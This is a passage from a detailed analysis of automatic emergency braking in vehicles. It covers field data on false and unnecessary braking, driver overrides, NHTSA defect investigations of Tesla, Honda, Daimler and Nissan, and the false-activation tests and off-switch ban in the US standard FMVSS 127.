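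Unnecessary braking was much stronger than false braking. Needed and unnecessary activations lasted 0.8 to 1.9 seconds on average and slowed the trucks by 6 to 11 mph. False activations lasted 0.1 seconds on average for one maker and 0.29 seconds for the other, and slowed the trucks by 3 mph or less. Counting only false activations would therefore miss most of the unwanted braking in these trucks.

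Unnecessary activations of the forward systems, including warnings, mostly followed something the truck's own driver did, such as passing, changing lanes or following closely. This fits the example of the driver who plans to steer around a delivery van. When a response was needed, the cause was more often the vehicle ahead.

The trucks also gave 8,604 warnings about stationary objects without braking. In a sample of 454 of these, 97% were false, and many came from overhead structures or objects beside a curve. If the trucks had braked each time, false braking would have been far more common, with more than 8,000 cases at that rate. Limiting the response to a warning avoided this, but it also meant that the trucks did not brake when a driver ignored a warning about a real stationary object.

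The Cadillac study could test for false braking only indirectly. Flannagan and colleagues looked for places where cars had braked automatically more than once, since a bridge or sign that triggers false braking should do so repeatedly. They found 55 such places, mostly driveways and parking lots, and at each one the same car had braked every time. This is weak evidence that false braking is rare, because the 1,021 cars were spread across 46 states and would seldom pass the same bridge. Among the 20 events with the largest loss of speed, the researchers identified one as possibly unwanted.

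Real events are difficult to judge even with good recordings. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, point out that simulation makes this judgement easy, because researchers can run the same scenario with and without the braking. The truck reviewers had to estimate from the video what would have happened without the braking.

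The vehicles in both American studies are also about a decade old. Current systems work at higher speeds and typically respond to pedestrians too, so they may intervene more often. But better sensors could reduce the number of interventions by removing false activations.

### What drivers do while the vehicle brakes

Drivers often brake too. In 286 of the longer Cadillac events, the researchers could separate the driver's braking from the car's. The driver braked hard enough to trigger brake assist in 33% of these events, more gently in 19%, and not at all in 48%. The events without driver braking lasted only 0.29 seconds on average, too short for most drivers to respond.

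In the 20 most serious events, those with the largest loss of speed, 18 drivers braked, and steering may have helped to avoid a collision in two. One car, travelling at 56 mph towards a slowing vehicle, warned its driver about 3 seconds before impact. The driver released the accelerator after 0.64 seconds and braked after 1.36 seconds, by which time the car had been braking for 0.16 seconds. The driver and the car together reduced the closing speed to 11 mph, but the vehicles still collided.

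Truck drivers usually braked before the system did. In the European data, they were already braking in 77% of cases when the collision warning came. Full emergency braking occurred in about 5% of cases, and drivers were already braking in 98% of those. Schindler and colleagues also examined 56 cases of full braking in which the driver had not braked beforehand. In 47 of them, the driver then braked, usually within half a second, which is too fast to be a reaction to the emergency braking. These drivers were probably responding to an earlier warning or the sight of the vehicle ahead.

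The other nine drivers (16%) did not brake at all during the few seconds recorded. Schindler and colleagues conclude that these trucks would probably have crashed without AEB, although the drivers may have been relying on the system. The 16% applies only to this selected group, and the driver did not brake in 0.4% of all cases of full braking.

Grove and colleagues found that drivers were looking at the road ahead in 97% of the AEB activations that were needed, so the system was rarely helping someone who was looking at a phone. These were professional drivers who knew that a camera was filming them, so the figure may not apply to ordinary motorists. Even so, drivers can watch the road and still brake too late or too gently.

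### Reading the accelerator and the steering wheel

A driver can also override AEB by steering away or pressing the accelerator. The car's software typically infers the intention to override from how far and how quickly the driver presses the pedal, or how sharply the driver turns the wheel. If the movement exceeds a set limit, the car releases the brakes or does not apply them.

Light pressure on the accelerator cannot count as an override, because drivers often have a foot on it when a hazard appears. In 249 of the 370 longer Cadillac events, the car was holding its speed or accelerating when the intervention began. Adaptive cruise control was rarely active, so the driver was probably pressing the accelerator in most of these cases. If any pressure had cancelled the braking, AEB would have failed in many of the situations it was built for. In one event, a driver was accelerating through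 11 mph when the car braked to a stop in about a second.

A sudden, deep press of the accelerator is a better sign that the driver wants to go on, but it seems to be uncommon. Schindler and colleagues examined 117 collision warnings given to truck drivers on main roads. In each case, the driver had not yet braked and the truck also applied its brakes, usually lightly. About 31% of drivers were pressing the accelerator before the warning and kept it pressed afterwards. Only three drivers (2.6%) pressed it again towards the end of the warning, possibly to override the system. It is unclear from the records whether those who kept the pedal down disagreed with the warning or had not yet reacted to it.

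Even a deep press of the accelerator can be a mistake. A driver who presses it while meaning to brake will feel the car speed up, and may push harder on what seems to be the brake. The pedal sensor then registers the same fast, full press as when a driver decides to overtake. Software that treats this as an override will cancel the automatic braking when the driver most needs it. The collision warning could contribute to the mistake if it startles the driver into stamping on the wrong pedal.

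Ignoring the accelerator would solve this problem, but a driver whose car has braked for nothing on a railway crossing, or in front of a fast-moving truck, needs a way to make it move. Some cars have a separate function for pedal errors, which cuts engine power if the driver stamps on the accelerator while stationary or moving slowly towards a nearby obstacle. AEB might treat the same pedal movement as an override. Speed and distance help to distinguish errors from overrides in a car park, where drivers rarely have a good reason to accelerate hard towards a wall. They help much less on an open road, where a driver might be accelerating around an obstacle.

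Drivers are less prone to this confusion when steering, because there is only one steering wheel. But a startled driver may also jerk the wheel without a plan, and the car may still hit the obstacle after it has started to turn.

Braking is much easier to interpret. A driver who stamps on the pedal almost certainly wants to slow down, so brake assist can safely add force. Flannagan and colleagues suggest that AEB could rely more on the driver's braking as a sign that a hazard is real.

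### Why drivers leave it on

Use must have been high partly because interventions were rare. During the whole study, 65% of the Cadillac drivers had none of the longer, higher-speed events, so most had little reason to complain. Lane alerts were far more frequent in the earlier General Motors study.

Drivers seem to tolerate even fairly frequent warnings if they consider them justified. In that earlier study, forward collision warnings sounded about once every 70 miles, over a hundred times as often as the Cadillacs braked automatically, and drivers still left them on for most of their driving. An early field test published by NHTSA found that drivers' acceptance of collision warnings was mixed because of false alarms, and that the number of alerts had no significant effect on acceptance.

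Drivers may be more likely to accept an intervention when they want what the system is designed to achieve. Almost nobody wants to hit the car ahead, whereas many drivers see no harm in touching a lane marking on an empty road. The braking records fit this explanation, since drivers and vehicles often braked for the same hazard, but they do not prove it. A driver can brake for a hazard and still resent the car for braking too. At the seven trucking companies in Grove and colleagues' study, safety managers were divided about AEB, and some worried about how it would perform in winter.

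High use can also mean that drivers have no lasting way to switch the system off. This cannot explain the Cadillac result or the 93% activation rate that Cox and colleagues observed, because the cars in both cases kept an "off" setting. The explanation matters more for newer cars, most of which do not keep one.

Inertia could still have helped keep automatic braking on in the Cadillacs, where full braking was the factory setting and 94% of cars showed no change during the study. Collision warnings also had a factory setting, the earliest of three timings, but cars spent 55% of driving time on one of the two later ones. The two settings are not fully comparable, because drivers could change the warning timing with a steering-wheel control that also set the following distance for cruise control, while turning off the braking required a menu. Still, many of these owners were willing to adjust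 the system, and few turned off the braking.

### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) intervenes even less noticeably. It compares the driver's steering with how the car is actually turning. If the car starts to skid, ESC brakes individual wheels and may reduce engine power to bring the car back towards the driver's chosen path. This often takes only a moment, and a driver busy with the skid may notice only a flashing light on the dashboard.

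Like AEB, ESC acts without a command, but it can detect what the driver wants much more easily. It infers the intended direction from the steering wheel and helps the car follow it. AEB often has to act against what the driver is doing, for example by braking while the driver's foot is still on the accelerator. Drivers are therefore less likely to feel overruled by ESC, even though it also controls the brakes.

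Drivers sometimes have a reason to turn ESC off. A car stuck in snow or sand may need to spin its wheels to get free, and ESC can prevent that by cutting the power. Many cars have a switch for this purpose. American rules allow the switch but require ESC to return to its normal setting at the next start. The high use of ESC therefore shows as little about drivers' preferences as the high use of AEB in newer cars does.

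ESC detects skids, not obstacles, so if a panicked driver steers towards a tree, ESC will help the car follow that course.

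## Investigations of braking without an obstacle

Drivers who suspect a fault in their car can complain to the maker or to NHTSA, whose Office of Defects Investigation looks for patterns in the complaints. If it finds one, it opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the maker for records. It may then upgrade the case to an engineering analysis. Sophia and Shah reported for Reuters that it must take this step before it can demand a recall.

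Four of these investigations concern vehicles that braked with no apparent obstacle ahead: Tesla cars, Hondas, Daimler trucks and the Nissan Rogue. None appears to have led to a recall so far. Most of the evidence consists of complaints, which record what drivers believed had happened.

### Tesla's cruise control

The Tesla case, which drew by far the most reports, concerned adaptive cruise control rather than AEB. The cars braked while drivers were using cruise control, either by itself or as part of Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, Tesla's packages that also steer. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case on 29 June 2026, states that the problem did not occur with these functions off. AEB in the same cars monitors the road whether or not cruise control is on, and gives audible and visible warnings when it intervenes.

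The investigation covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. Tesla and NHTSA together had reports on 25,900 of them, none involving a crash or injury. Drivers typically described slowing by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed. Slowing by 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², less than the 5 m/s² that Regulation 152 requires for emergency braking. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not come to a stop.

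In mid-2021 Tesla stopped using radar in these cars and relied on cameras alone. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data matched this change, and many drivers mentioned sunny roads with shadows on them. Image software can mistake a shadow for an object, and without radar the car had no other type of sensor to check the image against. This explanation is plausible, but NHTSA did not name a cause.

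Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 that addressed unexpected braking. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. It closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said it had not ruled out a defect.

### Honda's explanation and its owners' complaints

The Honda investigation concerns AEB, which the company calls the Collision Mitigation Braking System. The system uses a radar and a camera, and Sophia and Shah say it gives the driver visual and audible alerts before braking hard. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) opened the investigation after 278 complaints, covering 1.73 million CR-Vs and Accords from model years 2017 to 2019. Drivers reported that their cars braked at random and without warning, and six alleged a collision with minor injuries.

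In 2024 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and added the 2020 to 2022 models, which brought the total to about 3 million vehicles. By then it knew of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might relate to the fault. Sophia and Shah report 2,876 consumer complaints, but NHTSA itself had received 1,294, of which 31 alleged a crash. The larger figure is probably the total after NHTSA added reports from Honda's files and removed duplicates.

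NHTSA has not announced a cause, but its questions to Honda in *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024) indicate what it was considering. The agency asked whether incidents had happened near overpasses, construction plates, debris or traffic cones. It also asked how the system handles false targets, how far out of line a sensor must be before the car detects the error, and whether other vehicles' radars could interfere.

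Honda suggested that some customers may have had an "inadequate understanding" of the system and its limitations. That could explain some complaints. If a car brakes for a vehicle turning off the road ahead, a driver who saw no danger may report that the car braked for nothing. The braking would be an unnecessary intervention rather than a false positive.

Many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. Failure to reproduce it proves little, because a fault that depends on a particular bridge or angle of approach will not recur in a workshop. If the braking was normal, the design is in question, because even an owner who fully understands the system can be hit from behind when it brakes.

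One couple's account, in NHTSA's *Vehicle Owner's Questionnaire* (2022), also describes behaviour that a misunderstanding would not explain. Ten days after they bought a 2020 Honda CR-V, the husband was crossing a junction in San Francisco on a green light at about 5 mph. They say the road ahead was clear, the car braked abruptly without warning, and the accelerator stopped responding. The car behind ran into them, and the repair cost $4,360. The dealer found no fault, Honda took no further action, and the driver switched the system off.

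A driver who had only misjudged the system should still have received an alert before hard braking, although drivers can miss alerts. The accelerator also did not respond, even though the driver had a foot on it throughout. NHTSA asked Honda whether drivers must fully release the pedal before they can use it to override the braking. If so, a driver already pressing the pedal could push harder without any effect.

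The cars' records could settle some of these disputes. NHTSA asked Honda to match each complaint to the nearest stored braking event and to report the speed before and after, the duration, the maximum deceleration and the system that commanded the braking. American Honda gathered data on complaints, field reports and owners' lawsuits in August 2024 but marked the files as confidential, so outsiders cannot check how many complaints matched a recorded intervention.

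As of early December 2026, NHTSA appears to have neither closed the case nor announced a recall. In January 2025, NHTSA opened a separate engineering analysis of about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports. It had 475 reports of unexpected braking in those models, including three that alleged a crash.

### Steel plates and a bridge in Kentucky

In the Daimler case, a Freightliner Cascadia started to brake hard when NHTSA's researchers tested it with a steel plate of the kind that covers trenches during roadworks. Adler's *NHTSA probes Freightliner Cascadia automatic emergency braking* reports Daimler's response that the test did not represent real driving. When NHTSA opened the case in May 2023, it had 18 complaints of unwanted braking, which ranged from brief, partial braking to a complete stop in the lane.

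Road features can also trigger the brakes. In a letter to truck owners, Daimler Truck North America warned that a feature of an overpass in Kentucky interferes with AEB. It recommended that drivers avoid the overpass. It said those who used it anyway were least likely to trigger the brakes in the far-right lane and should be ready to override them in the other lanes. The company had asked the state's transportation department to deal with the feature, and Daimler's engineers believed that other manufacturers' systems would probably react to it as well.

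A limitation of radar would explain both incidents. Radar measures distance and speed well, but many automotive radars measure height poorly, so a plate on the road or a beam above it can return a signal much like that of a stopped vehicle.

Tesla's problem seems to have grown after it removed radar, whereas Honda's and Daimler's may arise partly from radar. Both can be true because radar's effect depends on how the software combines data from the sensors. Suppose that a camera and a radar each falsely detect an obstacle in 1 of 1,000 situations and miss a real one in 1 of 100. If their errors are independent, combining them gives the following error rates.

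| The car brakes when | False braking | Missed obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| The camera alone detects an obstacle | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Both sensors detect it | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 2 in 100 |
| Either sensor detects it | About 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Adding a radar can thus make false braking much rarer or twice as common. (Real sensors share some errors, so the actual differences would be smaller.)

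By October 2025, NHTSA had upgraded the Daimler case to an engineering analysis covering about 250,000 Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (NHTSA, 2025) counts 347 trucks with reports, 24 of which involved a crash and 13 an alleged injury. It describes one report as involving a death but lists the total number of deaths as zero. Daimler said the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by about 5 mph.

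NHTSA also compared the AEB systems that Daimler offered. Three versions of its Detroit Assurance system failed at similar rates, while trucks of the same models and years with Wabco's OnGuard system had a significantly lower rate of claims. This comparison is the best evidence on causes in any of the four cases. The trucks were otherwise alike, so the difference probably lies in the braking system. Driver misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation unless OnGuard's drivers were better informed. But the fleets that chose OnGuard may have driven different routes or reported problems less often.

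In April 2026, NHTSA asked Daimler for more data in the case, with answers due on 8 June (*Information Request ID EA25006-01*, 2026). On 27 May, it gave the company more time for some of the answers (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA25006-01*, 2026). No recall or closing decision appears to have followed.

### Nissan's software update

In March 2019 the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, petitioned NHTSA to investigate AEB in the 2017 and 2018 Nissan Rogue. NHTSA granted the petition that September and opened a preliminary evaluation of 553,860 vehicles (*False Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2019). The regulator had 129 complaints and Nissan had 750, for a total of 843 without duplicates. They included 14 alleged crashes and 5 injury incidents, with injuries limited to whiplash, bruising and the like.

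By then Nissan had already sent repair instructions to its dealers and started a customer service campaign. The company said in a statement printed by Claims Journal that it had told owners about a free software update to improve AEB. The update suggests that Nissan thought better processing of the sensor data could reduce the problem, but NHTSA named no cause when it opened the case.

The petitioners objected that owners could get the fix only during the basic warranty period, and that Nissan was presenting a safety problem as a performance improvement. NHTSA opened an investigation to assess the cause and frequency of the braking and whether Nissan's campaign was adequate. The Center for Auto Safety (2019) said the investigation should not delay action by Nissan. NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion since.

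### Reports per vehicle and crashes per report

Dividing the reports by the number of vehicles makes the four cases look comparable.

| Case | System that braked | Vehicles | Vehicles with reports | Reports per 10,000 vehicles | Complaints made to NHTSA per 10,000 vehicles | Alleged crashes | Crashes per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Cruise control | 695,000 | 25,900 | 373 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
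| Nissan | AEB | 553,860 | 843 | 15 | 2.3 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Daimler | AEB | About 250,000 | 347 | 14 | 1.3 | 24 | 6.9 |
| Honda | AEB | About 3 million | 2,876 | 10 | 4.3 | 47 | 1.6 |

None of these columns gives a false-positive rate, because the regulator's published files contain neither a count of false interventions nor the distance driven.

The number of reports depends heavily on who collects them. Tesla has about 39 times as many reports per vehicle as Honda across all sources, but about four times as many in complaints made directly to NHTSA. Daimler ranks above Honda across all sources but last in direct complaints, because nine tenths of its reports came from the company. Makers differ in how they record complaints and in which ones they judge relevant when the regulator asks.

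Publicity also brings in reports. NHTSA had 99 complaints about the Teslas at the end of 2021 and 314 on 16 February 2022, when it opened the case. (*Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2022) had put the number at 354.) The cars can hardly have become three times as likely to brake in seven weeks. NHTSA noted that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. The later decline is just as hard to interpret, because the software updates may have worked, but the news also faded, and some owners may have stopped using cruise control or no longer bothered to complain.

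Complaints about Hondas rose similarly. For the models in the original investigation, complaints to NHTSA rose from 278 to 1,081 by the time it upgraded the case, according to a copy of the regulator's summary in *Forward Collision Avoidance*, partly because the cars had covered more miles. The 2020 to 2022 models added another 213 complaints, or about 1.7 per 10,000 vehicles, compared with 6.2 for the older ones. The newer models may have had better software, but they had also been on the road for less time and were not named in the 2022 investigation.

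Exposure also differs between the cases. If a long-distance truck covers 100,000 miles a year and a car covers 12,000, the same false-positive rate per mile will produce about eight times as many events per truck. For the Teslas, only the miles driven with cruise control on are relevant. The totals also count vehicles, so a car that braked twenty times without an obstacle counts the same as one that did so once. Many Tesla owners reported repeated braking in a single drive.

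A rough calculation shows that the reports are compatible with very different rates of false braking. If each of the 3 million Hondas has covered 40,000 miles and brakes automatically as often as the Cadillacs that Flannagan and colleagues studied, the Hondas have braked automatically almost 10 million times. If 1% of those interventions were false, the 2,876 reports would cover about 3% of nearly 100,000 false positives. If instead every false positive led to a report, the cars braked falsely only once in about 40 million miles.

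Some of the reports may describe braking for a real object, so their number is not even a minimum for how many times the cars braked without an obstacle. Honda must know more, and NHTSA asked the company for its requirements on false positives and for the system's receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of real hazards detected against the rate of false alarms at each intervention threshold. The public version of Honda's answer includes neither.

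The number of crashes per report is biased in a different way. Crashes are probably overrepresented, because an owner with a damaged bumper has more reason to complain than one whose car briefly slowed by 5 mph. This could explain part of Daimler's high figure, since a trucking company may not report braking that caused no damage. But some crashes may be missing from the reports, because a driver hit from behind may blame the other motorist and never mention the braking.

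Even so, the difference between Tesla and Honda is too large to dismiss. If the Tesla reports had included crashes at the same rate as the Honda reports, there would have been more than 400, but NHTSA identified none. The Teslas probably braked less dangerously or in safer places. Their drivers could also usually cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator, something the driver in San Francisco could not do.

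### Harm from false braking

The danger to the vehicle behind depends on how much the braking slows the car ahead. At 70 mph, a car following one second behind is about 31 metres back. If the car ahead loses 15 mph over two seconds, as in a typical Tesla report, the gap shrinks by about 7 metres. Even if the car ahead stays at the lower speed, the driver behind has more than three further seconds to respond.

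Braking to a complete stop is much more dangerous than braking briefly. If both vehicles brake equally hard, the one behind avoids a collision only if its gap in seconds is longer than its driver's reaction time. A driver who follows one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit the vehicle ahead. Most of Daimler's false activations may well have been brief, as the company maintains, but the risk comes mainly from the few that lasted longer. Low speed protects only partly, because cars follow each other closely at junctions.

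Reported crashes are still rare relative to the number of vehicles. Honda's 47 amount to one for every 64,000 cars over several years of driving. MITRE's check on how often cars with AEB are hit from behind could easily miss an increase of that size, or even ten times that size.

Sudden braking can also hurt people without a collision. The Honda file has 93 injury incidents but 47 crashes, so at least 46 of the injury incidents involved no reported crash. One of the four injury complaints that Nissan received also involved no collision. The files contain much less information about drivers who were frightened but unhurt, since NHTSA has no category for them.

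Lost trust is harder to measure, and it can affect how drivers respond to real danger. Daimler's advice to be ready to override AEB on the Kentucky overpass was sensible there. But a driver who gets used to pressing the accelerator whenever the truck brakes on that overpass may do the same elsewhere, when the vehicle ahead has stopped. None of the four investigations tested whether this happens.

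Some drivers switch the system off completely. The San Francisco driver had few other options, since neither the dealer nor Honda had found anything to repair. If AEB prevents about half of front-to-rear crashes, as PARTS estimates, switching it off roughly doubles a driver's risk of running into the vehicle ahead. A false positive that prompts a driver to switch AEB off can therefore lead to a crash months later, without anyone connecting the two.

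Complaint files do not show how many owners switch AEB off. Probably few Honda owners did, since AEB was on in nearly all the crashed cars that Wiacek and colleagues examined, and those cars date from roughly the same years as the ones under investigation.

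## Rules on false activation and off switches

A defect investigation begins only after drivers have encountered a fault on the road, whereas a safety standard can set limits before a car goes on sale. The American standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB), FMVSS 127, includes two tests for unwanted braking. It also forbids carmakers from giving drivers a switch to turn AEB off. European rules require less braking and let drivers switch the system off for one trip at a time.

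### What FMVSS 127 requires

The US Congress ordered the standard in a 2021 infrastructure law. NHTSA began the rulemaking in June 2023 with a proposal, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, which drew over 1,000 comments, and adopted the final rule in May 2024. The rule covers vehicles rated at up to 10,000 pounds, which excludes heavy trucks such as the Freightliner Cascadia.

The current text of *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires AEB to work between 10 and 145 km/h (about 6 to 90 mph) when a collision with another vehicle is imminent, and between 10 and 73 km/h (about 6 to 45 mph) for pedestrians.

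NHTSA's track tests cover only part of the speed range in which a car must brake for other vehicles. The test car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 80 km/h with no driver braking, or at up to 100 km/h with a robot pressing the brake pedal one second after the warning. In other runs, the vehicle ahead is moving at 20 km/h or starts to brake 12 to 40 metres in front of the test car. The pedestrian tests use adult and child mannequins, and some take place in the dark.

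A car fails if it touches the target in any run. Carmakers asked NHTSA to accept, for example, five clean runs out of seven, because its older brake standard also allows repeated attempts. NHTSA refused, explaining that the older standard allows repeats to make up for differences in how well human test drivers brake, whereas in these tests the car or a robot does the braking.

### Two tests for unwanted braking

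In one false-activation test, the car drives over a steel trench plate measuring 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick. In the other, which 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* calls the pass-through test, the car drives between two parked vehicles. Both tests are run at 80 km/h.

The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 m/s²) to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce. A car could therefore pass even if it braked for no reason at 0.2 g for two seconds, losing 14 km/h. In the typical Tesla complaint, the car loses 15 mph in two seconds, a deceleration of about 0.35 g. That would fail, but only if the test reproduced whatever had triggered the braking.

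The false-activation tests leave out some known triggers. The test conditions exclude rain, fog and driving under signs or bridges. Many of the false warnings in Grove and colleagues' trucks came from overhead structures, and Daimler warned its customers about an overpass. NHTSA agrees that the tests are not comprehensive, but believes that they represent the most common situations and address known weaknesses of current systems.

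A pass is also weak evidence that false braking is rare. A car that braked for one steel plate in 100 would pass a single run 99% of the time. The standard does not limit the number of runs, but it would take about 30,000 runs without false braking to show with 95% confidence that a car brakes for fewer than one plate in 10,000.

### Whether avoiding contact means braking earlier

Toyota, Volkswagen and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association of carmakers, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule. They argued that cars would have to brake earlier to avoid all contact at high speed, and that earlier braking would cause more false positives and collisions from behind. NHTSA rejected these arguments in November 2024.

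A simple calculation supports the claim about earlier braking. In one of its examples, the Alliance assumed that a car can brake at 0.9 g after a build-up of 0.3 seconds. At 54 km/h, the speed in the delivery van example, such a car can start braking as late as 1.0 second before impact and still stop in time. The driver can steer around the van comfortably until about 1.2 seconds before impact, so the system can delay braking until that point has passed. At 80 km/h, the car must start braking 1.4 seconds before impact, when the driver could still steer comfortably around the van. The latest times for braking and for comfortable steering are equal at about 65 km/h. Above that speed, a car that brakes early enough to avoid all contact will sometimes brake for drivers who were about to steer clear.

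That braking would be an unnecessary intervention, which even perfect sensors cannot prevent, but the petitioners and NHTSA treat it as a false positive. Braking when there is no obstacle would become more common only if the sensors had too little time to check what they had detected.

The test in which a pedestrian steps out from behind parked cars gives the sensors the least time. The Alliance calculated that a narrow car would have about 0.35 seconds to recognise the pedestrian and start braking, or 0.15 seconds in the least favourable set-up that the test's tolerances allowed. NHTSA confirmed the problem with the tolerances and moved the parked cars further from the test car's path.

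Toyota and Volkswagen also asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. At 0.9 g, a car needs only 44 centimetres to lose its last 10 km/h, so a car travelling at 80 km/h could start braking only 0.02 seconds later. The change would help cars that narrowly fail the test, but it could do little to reduce false positives. NHTSA said the petitioners had not shown that allowing slow contact would prevent the increase in false positives they feared.

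The Alliance had a stronger argument about variation between test runs. It estimated that temperature, through its effect on the road surface, can change stopping distance by 2.5 to 3 metres, which a car at 100 km/h covers in about a tenth of a second. If any contact means failure, carmakers have a reason to set AEB to brake early enough for the worst run, and the cars they sell will brake just as early. NHTSA replied that variation would depend on the margins manufacturers choose, but larger margins would mean earlier braking.

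### What depends on the unchanged false-positive rate

NHTSA had too little data to estimate how often cars brake unnecessarily, so its economic analysis assumed that the rate would stay the same under the new standard. It called the petitioners' warnings of an increase speculative because they had provided no data showing one. But a lack of data is not evidence that the rate will stay the same, and NHTSA acknowledged that its estimate of the benefits would be lower without this assumption.

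Carmakers were better placed to provide the evidence because they can collect braking records from their own cars and compare systems with different intervention thresholds. The Alliance instead submitted a simulation of what might happen when a car brakes suddenly in front of a human driver. The simulation is relevant to how dangerous false braking is, but not to how often it happens.

The assumption has little bearing on whether the United States should require AEB at all. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 non-fatal injuries a year, with benefits worth 17 to 21 times the costs. Even at the lower ratio, additional false braking would have to cancel 94% of the benefits before the costs exceeded them. To do that, it would have to cause about 340 deaths and almost 23,000 injuries a year.

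Complaints suggest a much smaller number. The Honda investigation found 93 alleged injury incidents among about 3 million cars over several years. At that rate, the roughly 280 million cars and light trucks in the United States would have about 8,700 such incidents over the same length of time. Many injuries may go unreported, but even a total several times as large would be spread over those years.

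The Alliance also disputed the costs, which its members put at $200 to $4,200 per vehicle. NHTSA replied that the upper figure included laser sensors and head-up displays, which the standard does not require. If the true costs were five times NHTSA's estimate, the benefits would still be at least three times the costs, but false braking would need to cancel only about 70% of the benefits to reduce them to the level of the costs.

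The assumption is more important for deciding how strict the standard should be. The ratio of 17 to 21 compares the rule with having no rule, whereas Toyota and Volkswagen wanted a slightly weaker one. NHTSA calculated that allowing slow contact with pedestrians would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries a year, 31 moderate ones, 3 serious ones and 1 death. It valued this loss at $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the benefits of pedestrian AEB. (It also expected a loss in collisions between vehicles, but its data on slow impacts were too poor for a precise estimate.)

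A moderate increase in false braking could cancel a gain of that size. The Honda complaints imply 8,700 injury incidents over five years, or about 1,700 a year. If the no-contact requirement doubled false braking from that level, most of the gain for pedestrians would disappear. NHTSA's choice is still defensible, because a difference of 0.02 seconds in braking time is very unlikely to increase false braking that much.

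NHTSA also expected the risk of being hit from behind to fall as more of the following cars had AEB. It predicted that half of all cars would have systems that meet the standard by the sixth year. This would reduce the risk only partly, since current systems prevent about half of front-to-rear crashes.

### Recalls or a change to the standard

The Alliance argued that it was not "sufficient, or fair" for NHTSA to deal with false positives through its power over safety defects, which can lead to a recall. It said that if carmakers must make AEB more sensitive to pass the tests, false braking is a side effect of the standard, which NHTSA should change. The Alliance compared this to early airbags, which injured some people because they inflated with too much force. NHTSA dealt with those injuries by amending its airbag standard.

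NHTSA rejected the comparison. Early airbags needed that force to inflate as quickly as the standard required, so the risk was inherent in their design. No test requires a car to brake when there is no obstacle. NHTSA saw a closer parallel in airbag inflators that ruptured and sent out debris, which were engineering failures in products designed to meet a demanding standard. It added that carmakers must remedy an unreasonable safety risk whatever its origin.

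This answer is convincing for braking at shadows or steel plates, which is never useful, but less convincing for unnecessary interventions at high speed. If a car must start braking 1.4 seconds before a collision to meet the requirement, and some drivers would have steered away at 1.2 seconds, every car that complies will sometimes brake before those drivers would have acted. The requirement itself creates that risk, as it did with early airbags.

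NHTSA also argued that false braking occurs in too many situations for a fixed test to cover, and that an investigation can consider the circumstances of each case. It cited a Tesla recall over unexpected AEB activation as a precedent. But investigations can be slow. The Honda investigation has been open since 2022.

They also rely heavily on complaints, which cannot show how often cars brake without cause. In its final rule of May 2024, NHTSA discussed requiring data storage instead of the false-activation tests, but it kept the tests. Stored records of interventions could have helped replace the assumed false-positive rate with a measured one.

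### The dispute over an off switch

FMVSS 127 bans any control that would stop AEB from meeting the performance requirements. The ban covers off switches and settings that weaken the braking too much. Drivers may still be able to adjust the collision warning, but the car must pass the tests in every setting.

The ban has a few exceptions. Police vehicles may have a secure off switch. In other vehicles, AEB may turn off as a side effect when the driver selects tow mode, low-range four-wheel drive or another function that interferes with it. AEB must come back on at the next start unless the vehicle is still in a low-range mode for slow off-road driving.

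The standard allows carmakers to let drivers override AEB but does not require it. NHTSA noted that a car's software may suppress the braking after a substantial steering movement or extra pressure on the accelerator. The tests with vehicles do not check for this, because the procedure is to release the accelerator within half a second of the warning. A car whose driver could not override the braking could therefore pass.

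The Alliance and Volkswagen wanted drivers to have an off switch for unusual situations, such as racetracks, parades, off-road driving and support vehicles in cycling races. They also mentioned road features that cause false positives, and roof-mounted kayaks that stick out in front of the sensors. NHTSA replied that a well-designed system would detect the kayak and switch itself off, and that the existing exceptions covered some of the other cases. It did not explain what a driver should do about a road feature, such as a bridge, that repeatedly triggers the brakes.

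Volkswagen's records from Europe covered more than 30,000 cars and 12 million trips. Drivers deactivated AEB more than ten times in only 0.2% of the cars, about 60. They deactivated it on fewer than 0.005% of trips, about 600 in all, so a few dozen cars probably account for most of those trips.

These figures suggest that an off switch would lead to very few extra deaths. If American drivers used it a hundred times as often as European drivers, AEB would be off on 0.5% of trips, and the rule would save about two fewer lives a year. NHTSA did not accept European records as a guide to American drivers, but the Cadillac owners in Flannagan and colleagues' study, who could turn automatic braking off permanently, also left it fully on for 96% of driving time. Even if the rule lost 4% of its benefit, it would save only about 14 fewer lives a year, and the loss would probably be smaller with a switch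 that reset every time the car started.

A more serious limitation is that neither the Cadillacs nor the Volkswagens had to meet the new American standard. If cars that avoid all contact brake more often when drivers don't want them to, more drivers will want an off switch. The case for allowing one therefore depends partly on NHTSA's assumption about false positives. Few drivers will need a switch if false positives stay rare, and allowing it will do little harm. If they become common, more people will die because of the switch, but drivers whose cars brake for no reason will also have a better reason to use it.

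### Overriding and switching off under UN and EU rules

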